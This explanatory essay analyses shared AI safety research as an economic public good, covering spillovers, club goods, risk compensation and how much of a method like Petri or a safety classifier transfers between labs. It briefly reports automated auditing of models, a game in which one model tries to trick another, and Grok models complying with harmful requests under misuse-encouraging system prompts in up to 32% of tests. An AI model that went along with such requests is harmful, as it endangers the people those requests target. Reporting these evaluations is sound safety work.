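# Shared AI safety research as a public good: fixed costs and spillovers across labs

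## What does it mean to call shared safety research a public good?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system behaves in ways its makers did not want. Competing companies, usually called labs, do much of it, alongside universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what happens inside them, and train them to refuse harmful requests. Some of this work costs money once and can then serve developers who never paid for it. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep others from using it. They usually worry that too little of a public good gets made because everyone waits for someone else to pay.

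Petri, a free auditing program from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a recent example of shared safety research. One AI model acts out test scenarios with the model under examination, and another scores the transcripts for bad behaviour. Anthropic released *Petri 2.0* (2026), an updated version with 70 new scenarios, on 22 January. Eleven weeks later, its rival xAI published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new model. The report included results from an internal tool that xAI had built on Petri 2.0. Because Petri is open-source, xAI did not have to pay for any of Petri's development. xAI also ran Anthropic's test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and an OpenAI game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword.

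### Who pays, and who benefits

Writing Petri was a fixed cost, meaning it is paid once, however many models are tested afterwards. Much of that cost was trial and error. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that early versions of the automated auditor asked leading questions and set up obviously artificial scenarios. Some gave up after a single refusal, and others badgered the target. The team repeatedly read transcripts and revised the auditor's instructions until it did better. People who download the program don't have to repeat that work.

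A variable cost, by contrast, recurs with every use. In its safety report on the model Muse Spark, Meta describes a benchmark (a test with fixed tasks and scoring) of 20 research tasks. Meta ran each task ten times, with a high-end graphics processor working for 24 hours per run. That is up to 4,800 processor-hours for one model on one benchmark, and publishing the benchmark does not reduce the processor time needed to test the next model.

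Each developer also has an adaptation cost, the amount it must still spend to make a shared method work on its own model. xAI wrote its own starting scenarios by hand and reworked the auditing software to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic had already presented Petri's built-in scenarios and scoring scales as examples, and urged researchers to set their own definitions and check a sample of transcripts themselves.

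xAI's benefit from Petri is a spillover, a benefit from one firm's research that other firms receive without paying for it. Appropriability is the share of the benefit that the firm doing the research can keep. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each of five labs, and that the four labs that did not build it must each spend 1 to adapt it. Together the labs gain 16 after adaptation costs, which is more than the 10 spent on building the tool, so it is worth building. But the builder keeps only 4 of the 16, a quarter, and ends up 6 worse off.

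If a safety tool is worth more to one lab than it costs to build, that lab will build it even if other labs use it without sharing the cost. Anthropic's Petri may be an example, since the company has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a spillover does not by itself prove that labs build too few safety tools.

### Public goods and club goods

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes the usual way of sorting goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people out. An hour on a graphics processor is a private good because it is both rival and excludable, while a published auditing program is a public good, like a stable climate, because it is neither.

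Club goods, such as the paper's examples of academic journals and satellite networks, are non-rival but excludable. Some safety tests are also club goods. Irregular, a security company, writes hacking challenges for testing AI models and does not release them. Meta could use them by working with Irregular, but outsiders cannot, even though another tester's use would not limit Meta's.

That leaves goods that are rival but open to all, such as ocean fish stocks. The closest example in safety research is probably the freshness of a published test. Anyone can use the test, but once its answers get into developers' training data, a high score may reflect memorization instead of ability. Economists would call this use rival because one developer's actions spoil the test for the others. Meta saw signs of memorization on a set of machine-learning competitions, where two competitors' models appeared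 to have memorized winning solutions.

Software and ideas are non-rival by nature, but whether they are excludable is largely a decision. Anthropic's researchers had been building automated auditors for a year before they released Petri, and during that time only those Anthropic chose had access to the work. They included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which used a pre-release version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that stage, Petri was a club good with very few members. Anthropic made it a public good on 6 October 2025 by putting the code online, which did not change any property of the code itself.

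### Evaluations, interpretability and training methods

Safety research covers many activities, and there is little reason to expect the same answer for all of them. Three kinds matter most for this question.

Evaluations, such as Petri and the hacking challenges, test what a model can do or how it behaves. Most need only the ability to send a model questions or tasks and record what it does, so they seem to be the easiest kind of work to transfer between labs.

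Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, the numbers that pass through it between question and answer. Its software and general findings can be used on other models, while its other products fit only the model they came from. Outsiders often need access to a model's internals to apply even the software and general findings.

Safety training methods change the model. To teach Grok 4.20 to refuse illegal requests, for example, xAI trained it on worked examples that reason about the company's refusal policy. xAI describes this approach as "similar in spirit" to one published by OpenAI. It could read about the idea for free, but it still had to write the policy, produce the examples and do the training.

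A large fixed cost is not enough to make something a public good. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. It is a fixed cost because a company pays for the run once and can then serve any number of customers with the result. But the company keeps the finished model to itself and charges for access, unless it chooses to publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Rivals who each pay for their own pre-training run are therefore like manufacturers who each build a factory. The public-good question concerns the safety methods that developers apply during training, such as a procedure for removing hazardous material from the data, which labs can share without sharing their models.

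### Trout's argument for a shortage

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025), a law-and-economics article, makes the most direct argument that labs supply too little of this work. It ends by recommending compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer. The company did not fund the research, but the recommendation depends on there being a market failure, so it makes sense to examine the claim that one exists separately from the proposal to correct it with insurance.

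Safety research, like other AI research, mostly produces intangible assets such as algorithms and findings, and economists consistently find that intangible assets spill over to other firms more often than other assets do. Primary research, which explores new ground instead of refining existing work, tends to spill over a great deal, and firms have to pay for it up front. A firm with competitors sells less than a monopolist would, so it has fewer sales over which to recover that cost, and its rivals get part of the benefit. Firms in that position will spend less on exploratory safety research than would be good for society. Governments give grants for basic science for much the same reason.

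The argument depends on how much safety research is exploratory, and Trout concedes that a lot of it consists of marginal improvements to established techniques. The leading example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Firms have refined this method and its descendants extensively without outside intervention to correct a market failure, presumably because a model that follows instructions well is also a better product, so the firm keeps much of the benefit.

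Trout answers that refinement may not be enough for more capable systems. Many experts doubt that it will be, and some want to rethink how developers build such systems. The relevant fields are also very young. Trout describes the science of controlling untrustworthy AI systems as less than a year old and dangerous-capability testing as no more than a year old. Both figures are too low, since the founding papers cited are dated 2024, but two years is still young. Trout admits that the eventual mix of incremental and exploratory work is unclear, and concludes only that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory work.

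Trout infers the suspected shortage of safety research from general economics, and does not measure how much labs do or estimate how much would be enough. The nearest evidence in the article is about pollution. One study found that concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it, and Trout considers that literature too sparse for confident conclusions.

Research also does not spill over to other labs just because it is intangible. A training recipe is as intangible as a published benchmark, yet a company can keep the recipe secret for as long as its staff stay quiet. Intangible work is easy to copy only once others have seen it. The argument is therefore strongest for work that a lab publishes or that others can easily reconstruct, and weaker for work that a lab can use in private. Its strength also depends on how much the lab gains from its own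 use. Exploratory research that may pay off only for some future system, if at all, brings the lab the least private benefit, so Trout's narrower claim about exploratory work holds up better than a claim about safety research in general would.

### Safety knowledge, safe products and a safe world

Blomquist and colleagues approach the subject from international relations and focus on cooperation between states. The group of sixteen includes researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several Chinese institutions. They share Trout's worry about free riding, since the benefits of safety go to everyone while the costs fall on whoever takes the measures. They conclude, more tentatively than their title suggests, that AI safety "might be framed as" a global public good, and they offer a research agenda instead of policy proposals.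 They also point out that the inputs to safety research, such as computing power and specialised staff, are ordinary private goods. Techniques that make a model safer also often overlap with those that make it more capable, which gives a state or company a reason to withhold both.

Calling AI safety a public good is ambiguous because "safety" covers at least three different goods: knowledge of how to make or test safe systems, the safety of a particular product, and the world's freedom from an AI catastrophe. Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety is non-excludable mainly because the risks are global, so a safety measure protects people far beyond the place that adopted it. This is a good argument that freedom from catastrophe is non-excludable, but it does not show that safety knowledge is. A lab that invented a better training method could use it to make the whole world a little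 safer while keeping the method a trade secret.

Product safety has different economics because customers pay for some of it. Businesses prefer AI models that do not make things up or leak customer data, so a developer can earn money by fixing those faults. Trout's survey of the theory describes conditions under which competition for customers leads rivals with similar products to spend too much on safety. When the harm falls on third parties, as with pollution, the victims are not buying anything, so they cannot reward a careful developer or leave a careless one. Legal liability then has to provide more of the incentive for safety.

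The Grok audit shows that knowledge about safety doesn't by itself make a product safer. xAI used the tool derived from Petri to test how its models behave when a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, encourages misuse. Grok 4 went along with harmful requests in 16% of these tests, Grok 4.1 in 20%, and Grok 4.20 in 32%. xAI attributed the rise to the new model's greater skill at following system prompts, and it had already released the model publicly when the report came out. A competitor had thus used Anthropic's auditing method to find a problem in its own model. Whether Grok became safer as a result depended on what xAI did next, and whether the world did depends on every other developer too. The question of who pays for research that several labs can use concerns only the knowledge it produces.

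## How do fixed costs and spillovers affect how much safety research gets done?

Labs can fail to produce safety research that all of them want, or they can waste money by each producing it separately. Both problems arise because the research needs to be paid for only once, however many labs use it.

### Five labs and one tool

In an invented example, five labs could use a testing tool that costs 10 to build. Each lab, including the builder, must spend another 2 to adapt the tool to its own model. The adapted tool is worth 8 to each lab, so each gains 6 before counting the cost of building it. If each lab decides on its own, nobody builds the tool, because the builder would spend 10 to gain 6, even though the five labs together would gain 30 for that same 10.

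If the five labs split the cost equally, each would pay 2 and end up 4 better off. But if the finished tool is public, a lab that contributes nothing gets the full 6. Two labs are enough to cover the cost of 10, since they gain 12 between them, and the other three can then use the tool for free. Every lab would prefer to be one of those three, so whether the tool gets built depends on what the labs expect of each other. It will be built if two labs each know that it depends on them, but not if all five expect somebody else to pay.

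Now suppose that a regulator or a large customer requires the test, which raises the tool's value to each lab from 8 to 15. Each lab would then build its own tool if there were no shared one, because building and adapting it costs only 12. Five separate tools would cost 60 in total, while one shared tool would cost 20: 10 to build, plus 2 for each lab to adapt it. Sharing saves 40, but every lab would have had a test anyway, whereas when the tool was worth only 8, no lab would have had one without sharing the cost. The separate tools might also be of some use, since one could catch a fault that another missed.

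Total spending is a poor measure of how much safety research gets done, because labs that share a tool may spend less and learn just as much. They may or may not put the money they save into other safety work.

The labs in this example are identical, but real labs differ. A lab with far more customers might value the tool at more than 12 and build it whatever the others did. A lab with little expertise might have to spend much more than 2 to make another lab's tool work.

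### More competitors, fewer sales each

The example takes the tool's value as given. In practice, a firm's gain from safety research depends partly on how much it sells, and therefore on how many competitors it has. Daughety and Reinganum (2016) review the economic theory on this point in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*.

In the traditional model of product safety, a safer product costs more to make, and both the extra cost and the harm avoided grow in proportion to sales. A firm picks the level of safety that minimises production cost plus expected harm per unit. That level doesn't depend on how many units the firm sells, so a monopolist and a small competitor choose the same one.

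The result changes when firms have to pay for safety research before they start production, as they do with airbags or new drugs. A firm then weighs a fixed cost against a saving on every unit it sells. With more competitors, the industry sells more in total but each firm sells less, so it gets a lower return on its safety research and does less of it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in a simple version of the model a monopolist would sell 30 units, and five firms with identical products would sell 10 each. If a research project cut the expected cost of accidents by 1 per unit, the monopolist would gain about 30, while one of the five firms would save only 10 on the units it already sells.

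Competition also gives firms a reason to do more safety research. A firm with a safer product can take sales from its rivals, which Daughety and Reinganum call "business-stealing". In the example, this raises the firm's gain from 10 to about 17. If the project costs 20, none of the five firms goes ahead. If it costs 15, all five go ahead separately and spend 75 in total. The improvement is worth only about 59 to the firms and their customers combined, so they spend too much on safety.

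Firms are more likely to overspend when there are many of them and their products are close substitutes. On a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, the formulas in the review imply that five firms overspend above about 0.59 and ten firms above about 0.42, while two firms never overspend. AI models that do the same work for the same customers are presumably fairly close substitutes, so labs may well do plenty of some kinds of safety work.

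That would only be true of safety that customers can see. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 2015 model by Baumann and Friehe in which neither customers nor rivals can observe how safe a product is. Making a product safer then wins no extra sales, so firms invest too little in safety. Besides saving labs the cost of building one, a public test could increase safety research by letting customers compare labs' results, which would give labs more reason to improve them.

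The basic model counts only harm to customers. Daughety and Reinganum (2003) included harm to third parties in *Markets, Torts and Social Inefficiency* and found that too little safety becomes more typical as third parties' exposure rises. Trout adds that work on rare catastrophes gives an AI firm no clear or reliable advantage over its competitors.

Trout cites a survey as evidence that labs neglect catastrophic risks in particular. In it, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI systems, the total stayed at 70%, but fewer experts chose "much more". This fits Trout's view but is fairly weak evidence, because the experts were giving their opinion about priorities and may have known little about what labs spend.

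### What happens when rivals copy the research

So far, each firm has been assumed to keep its safety improvement to itself. Trout points out that spillovers weaken the business-stealing motive. In the five-firm example, if the other four firms get the improvement for free, the firm that paid for it gains about 3 instead of 17, because its product is no longer safer than theirs.

The five firms together gain about 17 from the shared improvement, and their customers gain about 42, because competition passes most of the benefit on to them through lower prices. If the project costs 20, even a consortium of all five firms would turn it down, although it is worth 59 in total. Getting the labs to cooperate therefore solves only part of the problem.

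A much-cited model of firms that share research comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to sell. Firm i does research x_i, its rival does x_j, and firm i's cost per unit is

A − x_i − βx_j

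The spillover, β, is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.3, research that lowers one firm's unit cost by 10 also lowers the other's by 3, and the other firm pays nothing for it. Research that lowers a firm's own unit cost by x costs it γx²/2, so each further reduction is more expensive than the last.

Once both firms have done their research, firm i sells

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

The term (2β − 1) measures how the rival's research affects firm i. The research lowers firm i's own production cost by β, which counts double in this kind of market. It also lowers the rival's production cost by 1, so the rival sells more and leaves less of the market to firm i. Each firm therefore gains from the other's research if β is above one half and loses from it if β is below one half.

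Firms that choose their research separately ignore this effect on each other. Firms that choose it jointly, while still competing for sales, take it into account. The amounts of research per firm are:

Separate: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Joint: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The two formulas differ only in that the one for joint research has 1 + β where the one for separate research has 2 − β. Joint research therefore exceeds separate research exactly when β is above one half. The table gives the results for one set of invented values (a = 160, A = 70, b = 1 and γ = 4), along with the amount of research that would be best for firms and customers combined.

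| Spillover (β) | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Best for firms and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 23.5 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 34.0 |

As the spillover grows from 0.2 to 0.8, the best amount of research doubles, because each discovery now helps two firms. Firms that choose separately cut their research by a third. If they choose jointly, their research rises again, but only to about a third of the best amount.

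At a spillover of 0.2, firms that set their research levels jointly do less research than firms that compete, because each firm's research mostly hurts the other and both profit from agreeing to do less. A joint research programme between labs therefore does not guarantee more research.

The size of the spillover depends partly on the type of research and partly on how much firms choose to share. In a correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that generic, early-stage research tends to spill over more than applied development. They add that firms that join a research agreement share more with each other than outsiders do, up to a spillover of 1 if they run an integrated laboratory. By that reasoning, the spillover is probably near the top of the range for a published method for testing any model and near the bottom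 for the details of how one lab trained one model.

However, the model fits only safety research that lowers the cost of every unit sold. A cheaper filter for screening users' requests would fit well, since a lab runs the filter on every request. A tool for testing a new AI model before release instead lowers a cost that the lab pays once per model, however many customers the model then serves, so the threshold of one half does not apply to it.

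### When sharing lowers a rival's fixed costs

A firm's profit is its margin on each unit times the number of units sold, minus its fixed costs. If fixed costs fall by 10, profit rises by 10 whatever the firm charges and however much it sells, so the most profitable price and output stay the same.

As long as the number of firms stays the same, giving a rival a free testing tool does not make it a tougher competitor. The rival has more money but no reason to cut its prices or sell more. By contrast, sharing a way to lower unit costs reduced the inventor's gain from 17 to 3 in the five-firm example. A lab that has already built a testing tool for its own use loses little by sharing it, apart from whatever it could have charged for access.

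This helps get existing tools shared, but it doesn't help get new ones built. In the five-lab example, the lab that built the tool would still spend 10 to gain 6. Sharing could also still strengthen a rival that is short of money, because a startup that cannot borrow enough might put what it saves on testing into training a better model.

Over a longer period, lower fixed costs can also bring in new firms. Suppose that any number of identical firms can enter a market with a price of a − bQ. Each has a unit cost of c and a fixed cost of F, and each chooses how much to sell given what the others sell (economists call this Cournot competition). With n firms, each sells (a − c)/[b(n + 1)] and earns (a − c)²/[b(n + 1)²] before fixed costs. New firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover F, which happens when

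n + 1 = (a − c)/√(bF)

With a − c = 100, b = 1 and a fixed cost of 400, the market has room for four firms. If shared tools cut the fixed cost to 100, it has room for nine. Each firm's sales fall from 20 to 10, and its earnings before fixed costs fall from 400 to 100. If the original four could keep others out, each would make a profit of 300, but with free entry that profit disappears. A firm that had already spent the 400 and then gave its tools away would end up 300 worse off.

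Entry on this scale requires a very large saving. In the same example, a fifth firm can break even only if the fixed cost falls below about 278, a cut of nearly a third. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in one year. If staying at the frontier costs roughly that much, a shared safety tool would have to save a newcomer about $1.5 billion to have a similar effect. A testing program is unlikely to save that much, since most of what a newcomer needs is computing power and staff to build the model itself. The risk of entry would be more serious for developers of small, specialised models, especially if the law required expensive tests.

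If new firms enter, they also affect the next round of safety research. A firm that sells 10 units in a market of nine firms has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of a new project than a firm that sells 20 in a market of four. Sharing one tool could therefore leave each firm with less reason to pay for another.

A shared tool saves time as well as money. A lab that waits for test results before releasing a model can release it earlier if testing is faster. Suppose a rival needs eight weeks to test its next model, and a shared tool reduces this to five. The lab that shared the tool loses three weeks of its lead. If it expects to win many customers in those weeks, it may prefer to keep the tool private even though sharing would not affect anyone's prices.

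This loss arises only if the rival would have waited for test results before releasing its model. Trout cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rush their tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release. A faster test doesn't speed up a firm that releases its model before testing it. It might lead such a firm to test first, since testing would delay the release less.

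### Would labs spend the savings on speed?

If shared research makes models safer or testing cheaper, a lab might respond by releasing more powerful models, or releasing them sooner, which would undo some or all of the safety gain. Economists call this risk compensation. In a 1975 study, Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

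*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through the argument for a single lab with no competitors. People outside the lab do an amount S of safety work. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with more capability and rises with more safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab and survival is worth C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without the new AI than a catastrophe. The lab therefore chooses C to maximise

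e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The lab's best choice of capability is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is less than k. Suppose k is 1. With 2 units of safety work, the lab chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If outsiders double the safety work to 4, the lab triples its capability to 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47%. Safety work lowers the risk of deploying a given capability, so the lab chooses more capability. If k is 0, the increase in capability exactly offsets any added safety work, and the chance of survival is always 37%.

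These results depend on there being no limit to how much the lab can gain from more capability. Suppose instead that the lab can currently reach a capability of at most 1. Doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 then leaves capability unchanged and raises the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. In aviation, for example, people hardly flew at all when aeroplanes were extremely dangerous, so early safety improvements probably led to more crashes by making flight worthwhile. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

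The objection is therefore strongest when a lab is holding back a great deal for safety reasons. It also requires the safety work to help with the more powerful systems the lab has been holding back, because work that only makes current models safer gives the lab much less reason to move on to the next generation. Even when the objection applies, the lab needs time to respond, and the risk is lower in the meantime.

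The post concludes that risk compensation probably cancels only part of the benefit in most cases. It offers no measurements for AI, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. Studies of NASCAR racing found a large effect, which makes sense because drivers can win by going slightly faster, but many studies in other areas found little or none.

Competition makes it more tempting for companies to use a safety gain to improve performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model in which several companies all learn of a safety breakthrough. Each company can use it to make its AI safer or to reach higher performance at the same level of risk. If they all choose performance, the world may be no safer than before.

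Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that the breakthrough would make the world more dangerous, because that requires restrictive assumptions about how companies compete and how far the breakthrough applies to more powerful systems. The single-lab model produces a more dangerous world more readily because it places no limit on capability. That assumption is hard to defend at any particular moment, when a lab has limited computing power and ideas, but it is easier to defend over several years.

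Oddly, both models imply that safety research does the most good when labs are reckless, because a lab that is already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response. One commenter on the risk compensation post argued that labs were in fact not holding back much, so safety work was simply beneficial. The post's author largely agreed, but saw a good chance that labs would show more restraint in future.

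In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from this proposal and models two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. In one pattern, the leading firm races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If that distance stays the same, faster safety research shortens the pause. The firm uses the gain to move faster, but the danger need not grow, and people get the benefits of AI sooner. In the model, both firms may also race without pausing, even when safety advances almost as fast as they can.

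*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers who divide their resources between safety and performance. Making those resources cheaper can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. Helping only the more careful developer often works if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its rival, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more so.

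The objection applies least to research that reveals danger. A lab that learns its model is riskier than it thought has less reason to hurry. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests evaluations as a way to reduce risk without encouraging labs to take more. But a lab that has delayed a release because it is unsure about the risks may go ahead once its model passes an evaluation.

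## Where does a shared method end and a model-specific implementation begin?

Labs share some parts of a safety tool and hold back others. In January 2025, Anthropic published the method behind its misuse classifiers, which are separate models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain how they write a set of rules, generate training examples from the rules and train a classifier on the examples. They note in a footnote that they left out certain details to keep the system secure. How much a rival lab gains from such a paper depends on which parts of the work it includes.

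### Four layers of safety work

We can divide safety work into four layers: ideas and protocols, software, datasets and trained artefacts, and the details of one model. As a rough rule, disclosing each layer reveals more about the lab than disclosing the one before it.

An idea or protocol is a description of what to do. A lab that receives one doesn't have to search for an approach that works or spend money on approaches that fail. It still has to write the software, produce the data and do any training. The description may reveal very little. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), who recount this in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that the early devices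 were simple enough to explain without compromising anything sensitive about the weapons.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report led by the company Astroware AI, illustrates how much work can remain after a method is published. Astroware took three things from Anthropic's paper: using written rules to specify the training examples, having AI models generate those examples, and treating harmless examples as seriously as harmful ones. It then had to write 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and produce about 1.26 million examples in 46 languages. Training the smaller of its two classifiers took 8 hours on two high-end processors, and training the larger took 31. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that comes to less than $250 for both. Astroware doesn't say what the examples cost, but with six sets of quality checks and translation by several large models, they presumably cost far more.

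The recipient of shared software also avoids writing and debugging it, but must still connect it to its own models, check that the results make sense and pay for the computing. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are general programs for testing AI models, and a network of government institutes has used both in a joint exercise. Bucknall and colleagues think programs like these probably reveal nothing sensitive. General research software could speed up a rival's work on more capable models, but so much already exists that one more program may make little difference.

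The third layer is datasets and trained artefacts, such as a finished classifier. Reusing them can save the recipient the cost of the data and sometimes of the training too. Astroware built its classifiers on Alibaba's openly available Qwen3.5 models, so it had no pre-training to pay for. Anyone can in turn download Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0*, but a developer that does so still has to choose how cautious the classifier should be, run it on every request and check how it behaves with the developer's own users. This check matters a lot because error rates can differ widely between languages. In Astroware's tests, the smaller classifier wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe requests in Indic languages, against 16.2% in a group of mostly European ones.

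HaloGuard reads text, so it can be used with any language model, but the linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) read the internal signals of the model they protect. A probe multiplies each signal by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. Another lab's model has different signals, and perhaps a different number of them, so the weights are useless there. That lab can still train its own probe on the labelled examples.

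The last layer consists of one model's training recipe, weights, safeguard settings and known weaknesses. Some of these would save a rival far more work than others. Weights could save it an entire pre-training run, while the score at which one classifier blocks a request is no help to a lab with a different classifier. Disclosure is riskiest at this layer, because competitors could use the recipe to build the model and attackers could use the weaknesses to get past its safeguards. Labs may still share some of these details privately.

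### How much of the bill sharing removes

Suppose n labs split the cost of developing a method equally. Each lab then pays

F/n + A + M(s + Rr)

where F is the cost of the common method and A is the lab's adaptation cost. The lab applies the method to M models, paying s to set it up for each one and r for each of R runs. A lab working alone would pay F instead of F/n, so sharing saves it F(1 − 1/n). However many labs take part, the saving is never more than F.

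The table compares two invented projects that would each cost a lab 100 on its own. In both, the lab has five models, and each model costs 2 to set up and needs four runs at 1 each.

| | Testing tool | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Common method | 60 | 10 |
| Adaptation | 10 | 60 |
| Five models at 6 each | 30 | 30 |
| Total for a lab working alone | 100 | 100 |
| Total for each of five labs that share | 52 | 92 |

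Sharing cuts the cost of the testing tool by nearly half but the cost of the training method by only 8%. Even if another lab gave the training method away, the recipient would still pay 90 to implement it. The saving is also a smaller share of the cost for a lab with many models. With 20 models instead of five, the testing tool costs 190 alone and 142 shared, so the same saving of 48 is only a quarter of the cost.

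When adaptation is most of the cost, labs would gain more from making a method easier to adapt than from splitting the cost of developing it. If good documentation and worked examples cut the cost of adapting the training method from 60 to 40, each lab that adopted it would save 20, compared with 8 from splitting the development cost. The four labs that did not invent the method would save 80 in total, eight times what it cost to develop. The inventor is best placed to write the documentation, but it has already paid for its own adaptation and gains nothing from making adaptation cheaper for the others.

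Running costs can be large too. The improved classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users, and a lab that copied the method would need a similar amount of extra computing for every request unless it found a more efficient version. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on competition law, lists several ways for labs to work together. One is to exchange methods and metrics, which avoids redundant work and so reduces F. Another is to share computing power for safety work, which doesn't make a run any cheaper but could let smaller labs do runs they could not otherwise afford.

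Sharing can also give labs a method that none would have developed alone, as in the earlier five-lab example. The formula doesn't include that benefit.

### What published papers leave out

Adapting a method often takes a lot of work because the published description leaves out what sociologists call tacit knowledge, the things researchers know about their work but don't write down. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use three categories of tacit knowledge from Harry Collins, who studied how scientists reproduce each other's results. Relational knowledge consists of details that authors omit because they expect readers to know the earlier work. Somatic knowledge is the feel for a task that comes from practice, and outsiders have to recover it by trial and error. Collective knowledge consists of a field's customary practices, such as the usual settings and training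 tricks.

Li and colleagues built an AI agent with a separate component for recovering each kind, and had it write code for 40 recent machine-learning papers. They then measured how far the performance of its code was from that of the official code, counting code that would not run as a gap of 100%. A general-purpose agent using the same underlying model had an average gap of about 80%, and their agent reduced this to 10%. In two of the three fields they studied, they also removed the components one at a time:

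- Without trial runs, the gap rose from about 10% to about 50%.
- Without the customs of the field, it rose to about 38%.
- Without the analysis of how each paper builds on related work, it rose to about 24%.

The most important component thus recovers what a reader can learn only by running the code and fixing what goes wrong. The papers were on subjects such as recommendation systems and forecasting, so the figures may not carry over to safety research, but they suggest that AI agents can take over much of the trial and error. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from 2025, and newer models would presumably do better. If agents make adaptation cheap, the common method becomes a larger share of the total cost, and sharing it saves proportionally more.

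Astroware learned one such lesson while building its classifier. An early design translated only the harmful examples into other languages, and the classifier came to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Translating harmless examples as well reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the mistake, so other teams can avoid it. Writing down tacit knowledge in this way lets others use it, but it takes effort.

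Gaps can also occur without commercial secrecy. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), researchers had AI agents try to reproduce 13 astrophysics papers from *Nature*. When a result did not match, the researchers first suspected the agents, but they found that 11 of the 13 papers had at least one problem that made it unclear how the result was obtained from the data. Astronomers have few trade secrets, so most of these omissions were probably innocent.

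Companies also leave things out on purpose, as Anthropic did in its footnote. *Procedural Knowledge Libraries* (2025) describes a case where the reason is less clear. OpenAI published results suggesting that its o1 models improved because they used extra computing power while answering, but it released no code or method for reproducing the graphs, so outside researchers had to try to recreate the performance without them.

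A gap in a published method makes the method partly excludable, whatever the reason for the gap. The lab that publishes keeps a head start, so it loses less by publishing, but the spillover is smaller. How much a rival can use depends on its absorptive capacity, which is the ability to use outside research that comes from its own expertise. A lab that has already built several classifiers can fill in the missing steps much faster than one that has built none.

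### Four tests for an item

The layers are only a rough guide to what a lab can safely share, because items in the same layer can differ a great deal. Four questions help place a particular item.

1. Does it work on another architecture, that is, on a model with a different design? A set of labelled texts does and a linear probe doesn't.
2. Does it expose how to build a stronger model? Testers look for techniques that draw out the best performance a model can give, since otherwise they might underestimate the danger. One of these was telling a model to "think step by step". As Bucknall and colleagues point out, it improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' system prompts.
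3. Does it help attackers? A list of prompts that get past a safeguard clearly does.
4. Does its value fall as more people use it? Test questions lose value once they enter training data, while a statistical method for analysing the results does not.

An item that works elsewhere is a good candidate for open publication unless it would help attackers, lose its value through wide use, or show competitors how to build a stronger model. In the first two cases, it may suit a club of trusted labs. In the third, its owner has a commercial reason to keep it from those labs too.

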